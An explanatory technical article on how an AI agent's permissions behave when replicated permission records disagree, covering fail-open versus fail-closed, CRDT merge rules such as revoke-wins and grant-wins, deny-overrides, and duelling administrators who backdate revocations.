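# How an AI agent's permissions should fail when replicated copies disagree

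## What does it mean for copies of an agent's permissions to disagree?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, such as reading files, calling outside services, sending messages and changing running software. Access control is the part of a computer system that decides which of those actions to allow, based on records of the permissions people have granted and withdrawn. Operators often keep several copies of these records so that checks stay quick and one broken machine doesn't stop everything. The copies can come to differ, and the system must then risk either allowing an unauthorized action or blocking an authorized one.

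Suppose a software company uses an agent to deploy new versions of its product. At ten o'clock a reviewer approves the deployment of build 42, and the approval reaches A, B and C, the three machines that hold the company's permission records. A few minutes later a security engineer finds something worrying in the build and records a withdrawal on A. The reviewer, unaware of this, records a renewed approval on B because the deployment is running late. A network fault keeps both changes from reaching C, which still holds the ten o'clock approval. The agent now checks C to see whether it may deploy.

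Each of the three machines is a *replica*, a copy of the permission records that can answer requests by itself. A *grant* is a record that lets an agent do something. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe it as delegating part of a user's authority under stated conditions, and they reserve *approval* for an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer. An approval is a grant that a person gives for a particular action. A *revocation* withdraws an earlier grant. The engineer's revocation and the reviewer's renewal are *concurrent*, meaning that neither person had seen the other's change. They would still be concurrent if the reviewer had renewed the approval half an hour later, with the revocation still stuck on A, because concurrency does not depend on clock time. A *partition* is the period in which C cannot exchange messages with A and B.

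C can make a *wrongful grant*, letting the agent deploy without current authority, or a *wrongful denial*, refusing an agent that has it. A system *fails closed* if it refuses whenever it cannot establish the true permission, and *fails open* if it allows the action instead. Some systems are designed to fail closed and others to fail open. The scheme in *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) collects evidence from several machines and returns a denial when too few usable records arrive. Electronic door locks often fail open. *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2025) points out that a business may accept some risk of an outdated policy admitting the wrong person rather than risk a network outage locking out its staff, including those needed to repair the network.

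Both policies assume that the system can detect when it lacks the information to decide. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for writing access policies, allows four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. This lets a system distinguish "cannot tell" from "no". Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for shutting down an agent's authority that similarly returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and no timeout changes that result to success.

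But C would not reach "cannot tell" from its permission records alone. They contain a valid approval and no revocation, so C computes Permit. To reach any other result, C needs other information, such as the time of its last contact with A and B and a limit on how old that contact may be. Without it, a system configured to fail closed can still fail open, because nothing triggers the fail-closed rule.

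### Why a cut-off replica has to guess or decline

Better software at C would not remove the choice. Eric Brewer proposed the reason in 2000, in what became the CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance). Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* proves a version for a service that stores a single value that clients can read and write. If the network can lose messages, no such service can both behave as though one server handled every request in order and guarantee a response to every request.

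Their proof carries over to build 42 with little change. If we ignore the renewed approval for now, we can compare two histories. In one, nobody has changed the permission since ten o'clock. In the other, the engineer has recorded a revocation on A, and A has confirmed it. The partition blocks every message from A to C, so C receives nothing in either history. Waiting does not help, because C would still receive nothing in both. Any procedure C follows must therefore produce the same output in both histories. "Yes" is wrong in the second history and "no" is wrong in the first, so C's only remaining option is to give no answer about the permission.

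For an agent waiting to deploy, a long enough silence amounts to a refusal, so failing closed in effect gives up availability. The wording of the refusal still matters. "Cannot establish permission" is true in both histories, while "permission denied" is wrong in the first, and whoever investigates why the deployment stopped will want to know whether permission was denied or could not be established.

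A replica can answer wrongly even when the network loses no messages. Gilbert and Lynch add that if messages have no maximum delivery time, a server cannot tell a slow link from a dead one. A replica that must eventually answer will therefore sometimes do so before the messages it needs arrive.

Under eager revocation, A confirms a revocation only after everyone who holds the old permission has dropped it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that a single offline agent makes this process hang or fail open. The engineer who wants build 42 stopped would be waiting for the machine she cannot reach.

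Jacob and Hartenstein distinguish the two broad designs by the order of their steps. In a coordinated system, the replicas first agree, then decide, then give access. In an eventually consistent system, a replica decides using the information it has, gives access, and then reconciles its records with the others. *Eventual consistency* has two properties. An update visible to one correctly working replica eventually becomes visible to all of them, and replicas that have seen the same updates have equivalent states. Neither property sets a deadline or covers the answers a replica gives in the meantime.

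In return, a replica decides without waiting for the network and keeps working during a partition. Matrix, a messaging system with more than 100,000 servers in its public federation, manages its permissions this way.

How much the missing deadline matters depends on what the agent does after a wrong "yes". Jacob and Hartenstein consider a shared health record. A patient withdraws a doctor's right to change the patient's master data while the doctor, cut off from the network, is changing it. When the revocation arrives, the doctor's copy drops the change and restores the old data, assuming a rule that ranks revocations first. This works because the unauthorized action was an edit to the record that the replicas reconcile. Banks can accept offline cash withdrawals for a related reason, since an audit can find the overdraft later. But by the time C receives the revocation, customers may have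 been using build 42 for an hour, and reconciling the permission records won't undo whatever the build did to their data.

### Conflict, lag and late change

In the example, A and B hold conflicting records, and C lags behind both. These are separate problems, but people often confuse them with each other and with a third, which is that permission can change after a replica has checked it. Fixing one does little to fix the others.

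The conflict remains even after the network recovers and the replicas exchange all their records. Every replica then holds both the revocation and the renewed approval, so more communication between them cannot resolve it. No further fact settles which record states the agent's real authority, because the engineer and the reviewer were both entitled to act and neither was responding to the other. Someone has to decide, either by asking the engineer and the reviewer or by fixing a *merge rule* beforehand, a function that combines two replicas' records into one.

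Until we have a way to settle the conflict, we can't say whether C would commit a wrongful grant by letting the agent deploy. It would if the revocation prevails. But if the renewed approval prevails, refusing would be the error, and C's "yes" would be right, though only by luck.

Without the renewed approval, the copies differ only because C has not yet received the engineer's revocation. A merge rule cannot help at C, which has no second record to merge. Delivering the revocation sooner would help, as would limiting how long C may rely on an approval without fresh contact, which is what expiry times on access tokens do. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for the identities of people and long-lived AI systems, requires that trust, once invalidated, not return as current trust because of replica lag, rollback or recovery. Rollback can cause the same fault even when the network is working properly.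 If an operator restores A from a ten o'clock backup before the revocation has spread, the only record of the revocation is lost.

Late change can happen even when all replicas are up to date and agree. Suppose the agent asks at 10:06 whether it may deploy build 42, and C correctly returns yes. The deployment joins a queue, the engineer revokes the permission at 10:07, and the build goes live at 10:10. No replica was ever wrong, so neither a merge rule nor faster copying would have prevented the deployment. The system has to check again closer to when the action takes effect, or be able to stop work it has already accepted.

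*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking permission at each tool call, when an agent tries to act on something outside itself, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start. This shortens the delay between revoking a permission and stopping its use, but doesn't eliminate it. Zhou and Zhang observe that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The service carrying out the request has to cooperate in cancelling it.

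### What an explicit permission proves

The dilemma of the late change long predates AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered what should happen when an owner revokes access to a file that somebody is using. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive. The paper leaves that question open, but it also lists eight design principles that security engineers still cite, and one of them seems to settle what C should do.

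The principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty mechanism for giving permission tends to refuse access, which users soon complain about, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to allow access, which can go unnoticed indefinitely in normal use.

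The principle clearly requires every replica to refuse build 43, because nobody has approved it and so no replica holds a grant. It is less clear about build 42, because C does hold an explicit permission. On one reading, that permission is enough, since a reviewer deliberately recorded it. On another, the permission must be in force *now*, so an old record from a cut-off replica is not enough. C would then have to refuse every request whose permission someone might have withdrawn during the partition. That may be the right policy for production deployments, but refusing so many requests is a serious drawback, and the principle alone does not specify when to accept it.

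Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning still applies here. A system that stores grants and then looks for revocations works by exclusion, because an old approval stays in force unless the system finds a reason to stop it. If the revocation message is lost, the system wrongly allows the deployment, and the log at C shows it as properly approved. The principle was meant to avoid this kind of unnoticed failure.

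Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires systems to check every access and designers to be sceptical about remembering the results of earlier checks. If authority changes, the system must update any results it remembered. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* treats every access token as such a remembered result, a cached copy of a permission that existed when the system issued the token. During a partition, though, the update cannot reach C, and the principle does not specify what C should do until it can.

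Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that refusal is a safe way to fail only if the state that follows it is safe. It was reasonable to assume that it was when systems were meant to let people use information, since a user who is refused more access keeps what she had before. The assumption is weaker when a request is for control over something that is already going wrong. If build 42 repairs a flaw that attackers are exploiting, a refusal leaves the flaw in place.

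The word "fail-safe" hides this disagreement. Computer security people usually take it to mean denial; according to Massacci, Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, even renamed the principle "Deny by default". In the door trade it means the reverse. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) defines a fail-safe lock as one that unlocks when the power goes off, and a lock that stays locked as *fail secure*. A magnetically locked exit has to release so that people can get out of the building, while a bank vault that opened in a power cut would be worthless. (Even "fire door" is a poor shorthand for a door that unlocks, since an electric strike, the powered catch in a door frame, must be fail secure on a fire-rated door.)

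Smith's example is a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter but insiders may use to leave in an emergency. Refusing entry and allowing exit both count as safe, so the word "safe" doesn't specify what happens to a request. "Fail closed" and "fail open" do specify this, without implying that the outcome is safe.

Agents make the choice more urgent, partly because they act quickly. An agent making ten calls a second can act 300 times in the half minute that a revocation might take to spread. Agents also hand work to other agents, which, as Zhou and Zhang note, can continue after the first agent has changed its plan. Zhu and Wang find that an agent's authority can also remain in queued messages, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials after the original process has exited.

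## How does a merge rule make a grant or a revocation win?

Once A, B and C all hold both the engineer's revocation and the reviewer's renewed approval, a merge rule has to turn those records into one answer about build 42. The usual tool is a *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT), a data structure whose merge rule brings all replicas to the same state without coordination. A CRDT guarantees that the three machines will agree, but whether they agree to deploy depends on separate choices, some of which look like mere bookkeeping.

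### Why the copies end up the same

Let m(x, y) be the result of merging states x and y. In a CRDT, m obeys three laws, which Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, writes as equations:

- Commutative: m(x, y) = m(y, x). It makes no difference whether A's records reach B first or B's reach A.
- Associative: m(m(x, y), z) = m(x, m(y, z)). A and B can merge before C joins them, or B and C can merge before A does.
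- Idempotent: m(x, x) = x. Receiving the same records twice changes nothing.

A reasonable-looking rule can break one of these laws. Suppose each machine stored a score for build 42, with 0 for "refuse" and 1 for "allow", and merged scores by averaging them. Averaging is commutative and idempotent, but not associative. Say A holds 0 while B and C hold 1. If A and B merge first, they get 0.5, and merging that with C gives 0.75. If B and C merge first, they get 1, and merging that with A gives 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent is allowed to deploy in the first case but not the second, even though the three scores are the same. Gillespie tested 26 methods of combining neural networks, and none satisfied all three laws, mainly because 25 failed associativity. The proposed remedy is to merge only the *set* of contributions, by taking its union, and then average the whole set.

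CRDTs are based on a mathematical structure called a *join-semilattice*. *Efficient State-based CRDTs by Delta-Mutation* (2014) defines it as a set of states with a partial order, written ⊑, and a join operation, written ⊔. The join of two states is their least upper bound, the lowest state that is at or above both. The order is partial because some states can't be compared. For example, A's state has the revocation but not the renewal, and B's has the renewal but not the revocation. When states are sets of records, x ⊑ y means that y contains every record in x, and the join is the union.

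Replicas converge if every update moves a replica's state upwards or leaves it unchanged. A replica's state is then the join of all the updates that have reached it, directly or through other replicas. By the three laws, that join depends only on which updates went in, not on their order, their grouping or how often each one arrived. Two replicas that have received the same updates therefore have the same state. A lost message only delays convergence, because the next full copy of the state carries the same information.

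A higher state in this order contains more information, but it doesn't necessarily grant more permission. For example, a state that contains an approval and its revocation is higher than one that contains only the approval, yet it gives the agent less authority. The convergence proof applies equally to a rule that always lets the agent deploy and to one that never does.

Whether a grant or a revocation wins depends partly on the *query*, the function that computes an answer from the stored state. *Keep CALM and CRDT On* (2022) warns that the guarantees about merging do not make a query's answers safe to act on. *The Free Termination Property of Queries Over Time* (2025) discusses a set that stores insertions and deletions separately and merges each by union. Its query returns the insertions minus the deletions. The stored state only grows, but an item can be present in one answer and absent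 from the next. If the item is a permission, the answer can change from "yes" to "no" even when nothing has gone wrong.

### One conflict under five rules

To compare the rules, suppose the reviewer renews the approval on B at 10:05 and the engineer revokes it on A at 10:06. B's clock runs three minutes fast, so B stamps the renewal 10:08. Below, g1 is the 10:00 approval, g2 is the renewal, r is the revocation, and p is the permission, "the agent may deploy build 42".

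| Merge rule | State at A | State at B | State after merging | May the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-writer-wins | revoked, 10:06 | approved, 10:08 | approved, 10:08 | Yes |
| Grant-wins (observed-remove set) | added {g1}, removed {g1} | added {g1, g2}, removed {} | added {g1, g2}, removed {g1} | Yes |
| Revoke-wins (two-phase set) | added {p}, revoked {p} | added {p}, revoked {} | added {p}, revoked {p} | No |
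| Intersection | no rights | deploy | both assignments, with no right in common | No |
| Visible conflict | g1, r | g1, g2 | g1, g2, r, flagged as a conflict | Undecided |

*Last-writer-wins* keeps the value with the latest timestamp. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines a version for sets, in which an item is present if someone added it after every removal. Taking the later of two timestamps obeys all three laws if there is a fixed way to break ties, so the machines converge. Here they converge on the approval, although the engineer acted last. If A's clock had been the fast one, they would have converged on the revocation. The rule favors neither grants nor revocations, and a badly set clock can decide which one wins.

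Choosing the later timestamp can fail even without a conflict. Suppose the network recovers within a minute, and the engineer sees the renewed approval and revokes it again at 10:07. A stamps this revocation 10:07, so it loses to the approval stamped 10:08, even though she had read that approval before revoking it. Replicas can prevent this by always choosing a timestamp later than any they have seen. That doesn't help with the original conflict, because neither machine had seen the other's change.

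The *observed-remove set* makes grants win. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018) explains that every approval gets its own tag, and a revocation deletes only the tags its replica has received. The engineer's machine had received g1 but not g2, so g2 survives her revocation and the agent may deploy. She can still withdraw the permission by revoking g2 once that record reaches her. This default suits systems where losing somebody's work is the worse error. Gillespie chose it for people pooling their trained models, where a contribution should stay unless someone explicitly withdraws it. In a production deployment, however, it lets an approval survive a security warning the reviewer never saw.

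The *two-phase set* makes revocations win. It keeps one set of every permission anyone has added and another of every permission anyone has revoked, and a permission is active if it is in the first set but not the second. The reviewer's renewal adds p to a set that already contains p, so it has no effect. After the merge, p is in the revoked set on all three machines, and no operation can remove it. A denial based on a revocation record is therefore final, but any approval can be overturned by a later revocation or merge.

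The observed-remove set and the two-phase set can both merge by taking the union of the same two kinds of record. A revocation in an observed-remove set identifies the particular approvals that the engineer had seen, whereas one in a two-phase set identifies the permission itself. A developer could therefore change which error the system makes by changing what goes into an identifier field, without changing the merge function.

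The two-phase set is a harsh way to favour revocations because it blocks later approvals of p as well as concurrent ones. *Set CRDT com Múltiplas Políticas de Resolução de Conflitos* (2019) offers a milder version with two kinds of removal. An ordinary removal loses to a concurrent addition, while a flagged removal beats it. An addition made after a flagged removal still restores the item. The engineer could use a flagged removal for a suspected security flaw and an ordinary one for routine tidying. The reviewer could approve build 42 again once the engineer had cleared it.

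*Intersection* is useful when a permission is a set of rights instead of a single yes or no. Weber, Bieniusa and Poetzsch-Heffter (2016), in *Access Control for Weakly Consistent Replicated Information Systems*, keep only the rights on which concurrent changes agree. In their example, Alice revokes all of Eve's access to a shared table and then adds an entry that Eve should not see. Bob concurrently gives Eve permission to write to the table and adds an entry for her. The merge keeps both changes on record and gives Eve the stricter result, no access. This protects Alice's entry but also prevents Eve from reading the one Bob added for her.

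Plain intersection would satisfy the three laws but be useless, because rights could only shrink. Before ten o'clock the agent had no rights over build 42, and the intersection of the empty set with any other set is empty, so neither the reviewer's first approval nor any later one would have had any effect.

Weber and colleagues avoid this by tracking which versions each change replaces. Let v0 be the original assignment of no rights and v1 the ten o'clock approval, which replaces v0. The engineer's v2 (no rights) and the reviewer's v3 (deploy) each replace v1, but neither replaces the other. After the merge, only v2 and v3 remain, and their intersection is empty. If the engineer later clears the build, the reviewer can record v4 (deploy), which replaces both. Only v4 is then left, so the agent may deploy.

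The machines have to share the history of the rights along with the rights themselves. A fourth machine that has been switched off since before ten o'clock might come back holding v0. Without a record that v1 had replaced v0, the others would treat v0 as another concurrent version and block the deployment again.

*ACGreGate* (Weber and Bieniusa, 2018) implements the rule in a Java framework. The database keeps all concurrent assignments and computes their intersection only when someone reads the permission. A new assignment replaces only the ones its author could see. The framework needs a database that makes changes visible in causal order, so that no replica shows a change before the changes it depended on.

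Intersection can also produce a result that nobody wanted. *Access Control Conflict Resolution in Distributed File Systems using CRDTs* (Yanakieva, Youssef and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a file's owner can read and write it. One change reduces the owner's rights to writing only, while a concurrent change reduces them to reading only. The intersection of the two leaves the owner with no access, while the union undoes both restrictions. The system therefore has to give up either some protection or some legitimate access.

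A merge rule can also decide by rank, so that either a grant or a revocation can win. *Distributed Access Control for Collaborative Applications using CRDTs* (Rault, Ignat and Perrin, 2022) lets the change by the person with the higher role prevail, and uses the smaller set of rights when the roles are equal. If the company ranks the reviewer above the security engineer, build 42 goes out.

Finally, a system can merge conflicting records without choosing a winner. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) does this for memory that several AI agents share. Replicas merge by taking the union of unchangeable records, and a later step lists the incompatible ones as a conflict. A resolver can then pick one or abstain, but it cannot rewrite the records. For build 42, the deployment service could return Indeterminate and send the conflict to the engineer and the reviewer. Zhu and Wang treat conflicting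 evidence about an agent's shutdown like missing evidence, and prove that the order of merging makes no difference.

In 50 synthetic agent tasks, a memory that kept only one value led to confident errors in 40% of cases, even after the agent had a chance to check. Keeping the conflict visible reduced the rate to 20% when the resolver picked a value readily, and to zero when it abstained on close conflicts.

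In another of Volkov and colleagues' tests, which used 282 questions about conflicting facts, abstaining on close conflicts lost 92 right answers and avoided only one wrong one. Always taking the latest value was right 97.5% of the time and wrong 2.5% of the time. Abstaining lowered those rates to 64.9% and 2.1%. The latest fact was usually correct in this benchmark, which favors the simple rule, and neither test involved permissions. But a company that sends every conflict to a person should expect that a simple rule would have resolved many of them correctly.

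### What one revocation guarantees

The fullest case for revoke-wins in access control comes from Sidibe (2025), in *Policy-CRDT*, which applies the two-phase set to policies replicated across cloud providers. A policy consists of a unique identifier, a condition that says which requests it covers, and an effect, either permit or deny. The replicas merge only the identifiers. Each state is a pair (Added, Revoked), and

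Active = Added \ Revoked,

that is, every identifier in the first set that is not in the second. Merging takes the union of the two Added sets and the union of the two Revoked sets.

Sidibe proves that the replicas converge if they keep exchanging states, every message eventually arrives, and people stop making changes. The safety result is that if anyone revokes a permit policy's identifier on any replica, the policy is inactive on every replica in the final state. The proof is that the revocation adds the identifier to one replica's Revoked set, and union never removes anything, so the identifier is in every replica's final Revoked set.

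Sidibe then compares the rules by the share of "dangerous" states, in which a policy stays active even though someone tried to revoke it. Let c be the fraction of a policy's updates that are part of a conflict between a grant and a concurrent revocation. The dangerous share is c/2 under last-writer-wins, c under grant-wins and 0 under revoke-wins. For c = 0.5, the shares are 25%, 50% and 0%.

These figures restate the model's assumptions and are not measurements. The model assumes that a grant wins half of all conflicts under last-writer-wins, all of them under grant-wins and none under revoke-wins. The half is doubtful, since one machine with a fast clock would win far more often than that. The comparison also counts only one kind of error. If we instead count the conflicts in which a policy ends up inactive despite a concurrent grant, the same assumptions give c/2, 0 and c, and revoke-wins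 does worst. The model doesn't establish which count matters more. Sidibe assumes from the start that excess permission is much worse than a temporary refusal.

The zero also describes only the final state. Sidibe estimates that a revocation needs about log₂ N rounds of messages to reach N replicas, or six rounds for 64 replicas, assuming a fully connected network. Until the revocation reaches C, C can make a wrongful grant, which is worse than the temporary refusal of legitimate operations that *Policy-CRDT* describes as the worst effect of a partition.

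The effect of a late revocation depends on the kind of action. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for sharing data between devices that do not trust each other. In this system, if a write is concurrent with the revocation of its author's permission, the replicas may apply it at first, but they remove it when the revocation arrives. A device that loses permission to read may still receive data written before the revocation or concurrently with it, because another device might already have sent that data, and nobody can retrieve it.

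In their example, a shift engineer's tablet is stolen. When a colleague revokes its access, she has seen one note from the tablet but not a second. The first note stays, but the second disappears even if the engineer wrote it before the theft.

Undoing a write takes much longer than making one. With 100,000 updates on record, Kuessner and colleagues measured 147 to 194 milliseconds to recompute the data after a late revocation, compared with about 0.11 milliseconds to create, send and receive an ordinary update. When the revocation affected only the latest update, a saved snapshot reduced the time from 194 milliseconds to 2. For shared notes, letting the revocation win is worth this delay. But a deployment is more like a read, in that recomputing the data can't undo it, so the merge rule can affect only what the agent does next.

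### What revoke-wins costs

The Revoked set in a two-phase set never gets smaller. Deleting old entries can bring permissions back. Preguiça explains that without some record of the deletion, a replica cannot distinguish an identifier that someone deleted from one that never existed. If A and B erased all trace of p to save space, C could return with its ten o'clock approval, and the merge would accept p as new.

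Sidibe suggests clearing old revocations after the replicas agree on a cut-off, or splitting the policies into domains with separate records. Agreeing on a cut-off requires some of the coordination that CRDTs are meant to avoid, though not for each decision. An agent platform that issues a separate approval for every tool call would accumulate revocation records quickly.

Another cost is that nobody can grant a revoked identifier again. If the engineer finds that build 42 was safe after all, the reviewer has to issue the permission under a new identifier. Sidibe notes that this is good for the audit trail, but it also affects the conflict in our example.

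Suppose B gives every approval a fresh identifier, so the reviewer's renewal is q rather than p. After the merge, the Added set is {p, q}, the Revoked set is {p}, and q is active, so the agent may deploy. Sidibe's theorem still holds because p is inactive everywhere. However, the theorem only rules out the return of a revoked identifier, and the engineer wanted to stop a deployment. With a fresh identifier for every approval, the revoke-wins set gives the same answer as the grant-wins set.

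One remedy is to specify in the revocation what is forbidden, instead of the record that allowed it. *StateFuse* lets a correction target either one exact record or a meaning. A correction by meaning also cancels matching records that arrive later. In a test with 13 cases, corrections by exact identifier kept the old claim from returning in ten, and corrections by meaning did so in all 13. For build 42, a revocation by meaning would cancel both p and q, but it would also cancel the approval that the reviewer records next week, after the engineer has cleared the build. To block the concurrent renewal but accept the later one, the replicas need to record which approvals came after the revocation, as the version histories of Weber and colleagues do.

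Even an unjustified revocation also wins under revoke-wins, so the rule gives considerable power to anyone allowed to revoke. *ERA* (Dougal, 2026) describes administrators who use that power against each other.

### When removing a rule opens access

Programmers usually say *add-wins* and *remove-wins* instead of grant-wins and revoke-wins. The terms match only if the stored items are permissions. Many policy systems also store prohibitions, for which add-wins means revoke-wins and remove-wins means grant-wins.

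A remove-wins set has a reputation for caution, but it can allow an action when the items it stores are deny rules. Suppose the company lets its agent deploy any build that passes the tests, and uses deny rules to hold back particular builds. The engineer has blocked build 42 with a deny rule, d. During a partition, an administrator on B removes d because he thinks the problem is fixed. On A, the engineer finds that it isn't and records d again. When the replicas merge, the removal wins and d disappears from all of them. The general permission then applies, and the agent deploys the build.

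*Policy-CRDT* is open to this error. Its policies can either permit or deny, and its replicas handle the identifiers of both kinds in the same way. The theorem that one revocation finally deactivates a policy is a safety result only for permit policies, and Sidibe states it for those. But one of the paper's stated goals is broader. It says that revoking a policy should never make the whole set less strict, which revoking a deny policy can do.

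The fix is to let the operation that restricts access win, so removal should win for permissions and addition should win for prohibitions. *Composing and Decomposing Op-Based CRDTs with Semidirect Products* (2020) constructs the remove-wins set from the add-wins set by switching the roles of adding and removing, so supporting both requires little new machinery.

Intersection has the same weakness when it merges lists of forbidden actions, which need a union instead. If one administrator forbids {deploy, delete} and another forbids {delete}, the intersection is {delete}, so the agent may now deploy.

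### Why deny-overrides is not a merge rule

XACML, an older OASIS standard for access policies, includes a *combining algorithm* called deny-overrides, under which the result is deny if any rule that applies to a request returns deny. This resembles revoke-wins, but it combines the policies available to one decision point when answering one request. Sidibe notes that XACML's combining algorithms do not address replication between regions.

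C holds one permit and no denials, so deny-overrides returns Permit, which is correct by its own definition. Even after the merge, there may be no denial to override the permit, because the engineer revokes an approval by removing a permit rule, which does not necessarily create a deny rule. If the renewed approval survives the merge as the only rule, deny-overrides allows the deployment.

The two mechanisms can work together if the engineer records her objection as a deny rule. The replicas keep that rule alongside the reviewer's renewed approval, and deny-overrides refuses the deployment on every replica that has received both, as revoke-wins would. But somebody must be able to lift the deny rule later, so the replicas also need a merge rule for removing it. That rule should be add-wins, for the reason given above.

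Revoke-wins and deny-overrides can also miss a danger that comes from two permissions together. Weber and Bieniusa mention a policy under which no consultant may work for two competing companies. One administrator assigns Charly to company A while another, on a different server, assigns him to company B. Each assignment is valid on the server that accepts it. Neither mechanism blocks the combination, because there is no revocation or deny rule to apply.

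An agent's permissions can combine in the same way. A company might let its agent read customer records or send messages to outsiders, but not both. If two administrators each grant one of these rights during a partition, all five rules can accept both grants, since they concern different permissions. The replicas then converge on a state in which the agent can send customer records to outsiders. To prevent this, the system has to check the agent's combined permissions when it asks to act, or make the administrators' machines coordinate before either grant takes effect.

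## What if the people revoking permissions revoke each other?

The engineer's revocation of build 42 counts only because she has the right to revoke. That right is also a permission, stored in the same replicated records, and somebody else may be able to revoke it.

Suppose two administrators, Priya and Tom, manage the agent's permissions. They have equal power, and each can change anyone's role, including the other's. During a partition, Priya hears that somebody has stolen Tom's password, so she revokes his role. Tom hears the same about Priya and revokes hers. When the network recovers, every replica holds both revocations. *ERA* calls this the *duelling admins* problem.

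A revoke-wins rule can't settle the conflict between Priya and Tom, because both records are revocations. Each is valid only if the other did not take effect first, since an administrator who has been removed can't remove anyone else. Whichever of them remains an administrator will decide whether the agent may deploy.

In *ERA*, Dougal sets three requirements for a solution. People must be able to record changes while cut off from everyone else, nobody may use a permission they lack, and nobody may influence the outcome of a conflict, even one they manufactured. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a removed administrator can easily manufacture a conflict.

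### How a removed administrator backdates a revocation

Systems that expect some dishonest participants often keep their records in a *hash-linked graph*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find two pieces with the same one. Each change to the records is an *event*. Its author signs it and includes the hashes of the latest events on the author's machine. Those events include the hashes of earlier ones, so the links determine the whole history behind each event. Replicas treat two events as concurrent if no chain of links leads from either one to the other.

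This prevents several forgeries. Tom can't write an event in Priya's name without her signing key. He can't alter an old event or add something to the history behind it, because its hash would change and later links would no longer match. He also can't keep two replicas permanently inconsistent by sending them different events under one identifier. The identifier is the hash, so different events have different identifiers, and a replica can request any missing event that a later event links to.

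But Tom can leave links out. As Kuessner and colleagues point out, hash links prevent an author from falsely placing one event before another, but not from omitting events the author has seen. *Backdating* exploits this gap:

1. Priya and Tom both hold event e, the latest change. Priya records p, which revokes Tom's role, and links it to e.
2. Tom's machine receives p. Honest software would link his next event to p, and the other replicas would reject any administrative change in it.
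3. Tom alters his software and records t, which revokes Priya's role. He links t to e and leaves out p.
4. C checks t against the history that t links to. Tom was an administrator at that point, so C stores the event.
5. No links connect p and t, so every replica treats them as concurrent. Tom has turned his removal into a duel.

The other replicas can sometimes catch him. If Tom had written another event after receiving p and linked it honestly, that event and t would be concurrent, although both are his. A protocol can forbid users from creating concurrent events. One proposal, Blocklace, excludes anyone who does, but Dougal considers that impractical. The replicas still wouldn't agree on which of the two events was backdated, and an honest user can cause the same pattern by restoring a phone from a backup that lacks the latest events. If Tom wrote nothing between p and t, the pattern doesn't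 appear.

Dougal argues that inspecting the graph more cleverly would not help, because two different histories can produce the same graph. In the first, Tom revoked Priya's role during a real partition, before p reached him. In the second, he received p and retaliated. A merge rule's only input is the graph, so any rule that guarantees Priya wins against retaliation also guarantees she wins in the first history, where Tom acted honestly and may have been right. Timestamps don't distinguish the two histories either, since Tom writes his own.

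By this argument, a rule based only on the graph can't defeat every retaliation and also give both administrators a fair chance. An unfair rule that names the winner in advance could still defeat every retaliation, and several systems have chosen such a rule.

### How each way of settling the duel fails

The simplest answer is to accept both revocations. p2panda, a software library for managing groups without a central server, does this by default. Both managers lose their roles, and their other concurrent actions become invalid, along with anything that depended on those actions. But Tom has already lost his role, so he loses nothing by backdating a revocation that removes Priya too. If they were the only administrators, nobody is left to approve the agent's work or stop it.

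He can do more damage by linking t to an older event, as long as he was already an administrator then. Anything Priya has done since that event that is missing from t's history counts as concurrent with her removal and becomes invalid. If she had revoked the agent's permission to deploy, that revocation is invalid too, so the old approval applies again and the agent wrongly regains the permission under a rule designed for caution.

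Rejecting both revocations is worse for security because Tom's backdated event cancels his own removal, and he can backdate another whenever Priya tries again. A thief with Tom's password could keep Tom's role indefinitely.

*Byzantine Eventual Consistency and Local-First Access Control* (Kleppmann, 2025) discusses *seniority ranking*, which settles in advance whose revocation takes precedence. The group's creator has rank 1, anyone added by a person of rank i has rank i + 1, and hashes break ties. If Priya is senior to Tom, his retaliation fails. But if Tom is senior, Priya can never remove him, because he can always backdate a revocation that overrides hers. The ranking also doesn't make resignations binding. If Tom gives up his role and later backdates a revocation of Priya's role, both events have the same author and therefore the same rank, so the tie-break depends on details of the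 events, which Tom controls.

Deciding by timestamp or event hash gives each administrator of equal rank a chance of winning if they are all honest. A dishonest one can choose an early timestamp, or keep changing an irrelevant detail of the event until its hash wins. Suppose the lower hash wins and Priya's is lower than 99.9% of possible values. Tom then needs about 1,000 attempts on average, which an ordinary laptop can make almost at once. If Priya does the same, the replicas reverse the result each time she or Tom produces a lower hash, and the agent's permissions change each time too.

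A majority vote, in which every administrator reports which revocation arrived first, can be rigged with fake voters. Tom can backdate events that promote several of his own accounts to administrator. Dougal accepts that control over account creation would mitigate this, and a company that issues one account per employee may have that control. But with only two administrators, neither can outvote the other. A vote among servers would add little in Matrix, the messaging system. In a random sample of about nine million Matrix rooms, 213,490 had at least three users with special powers, and those users' accounts mostly shared a single domain.

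Finally, a system can forbid administrators of equal rank from removing each other. robin.town's *The Magic of Distributed Access Control* (2024) recommends this, partly because one stolen account could otherwise lock out every other administrator, even in a centralized system. Matrix has long had such a rule. *MSC3510*, a proposal to relax it, describes the drawback that nobody of equal rank can remove an administrator who becomes abusive or loses control of an account.

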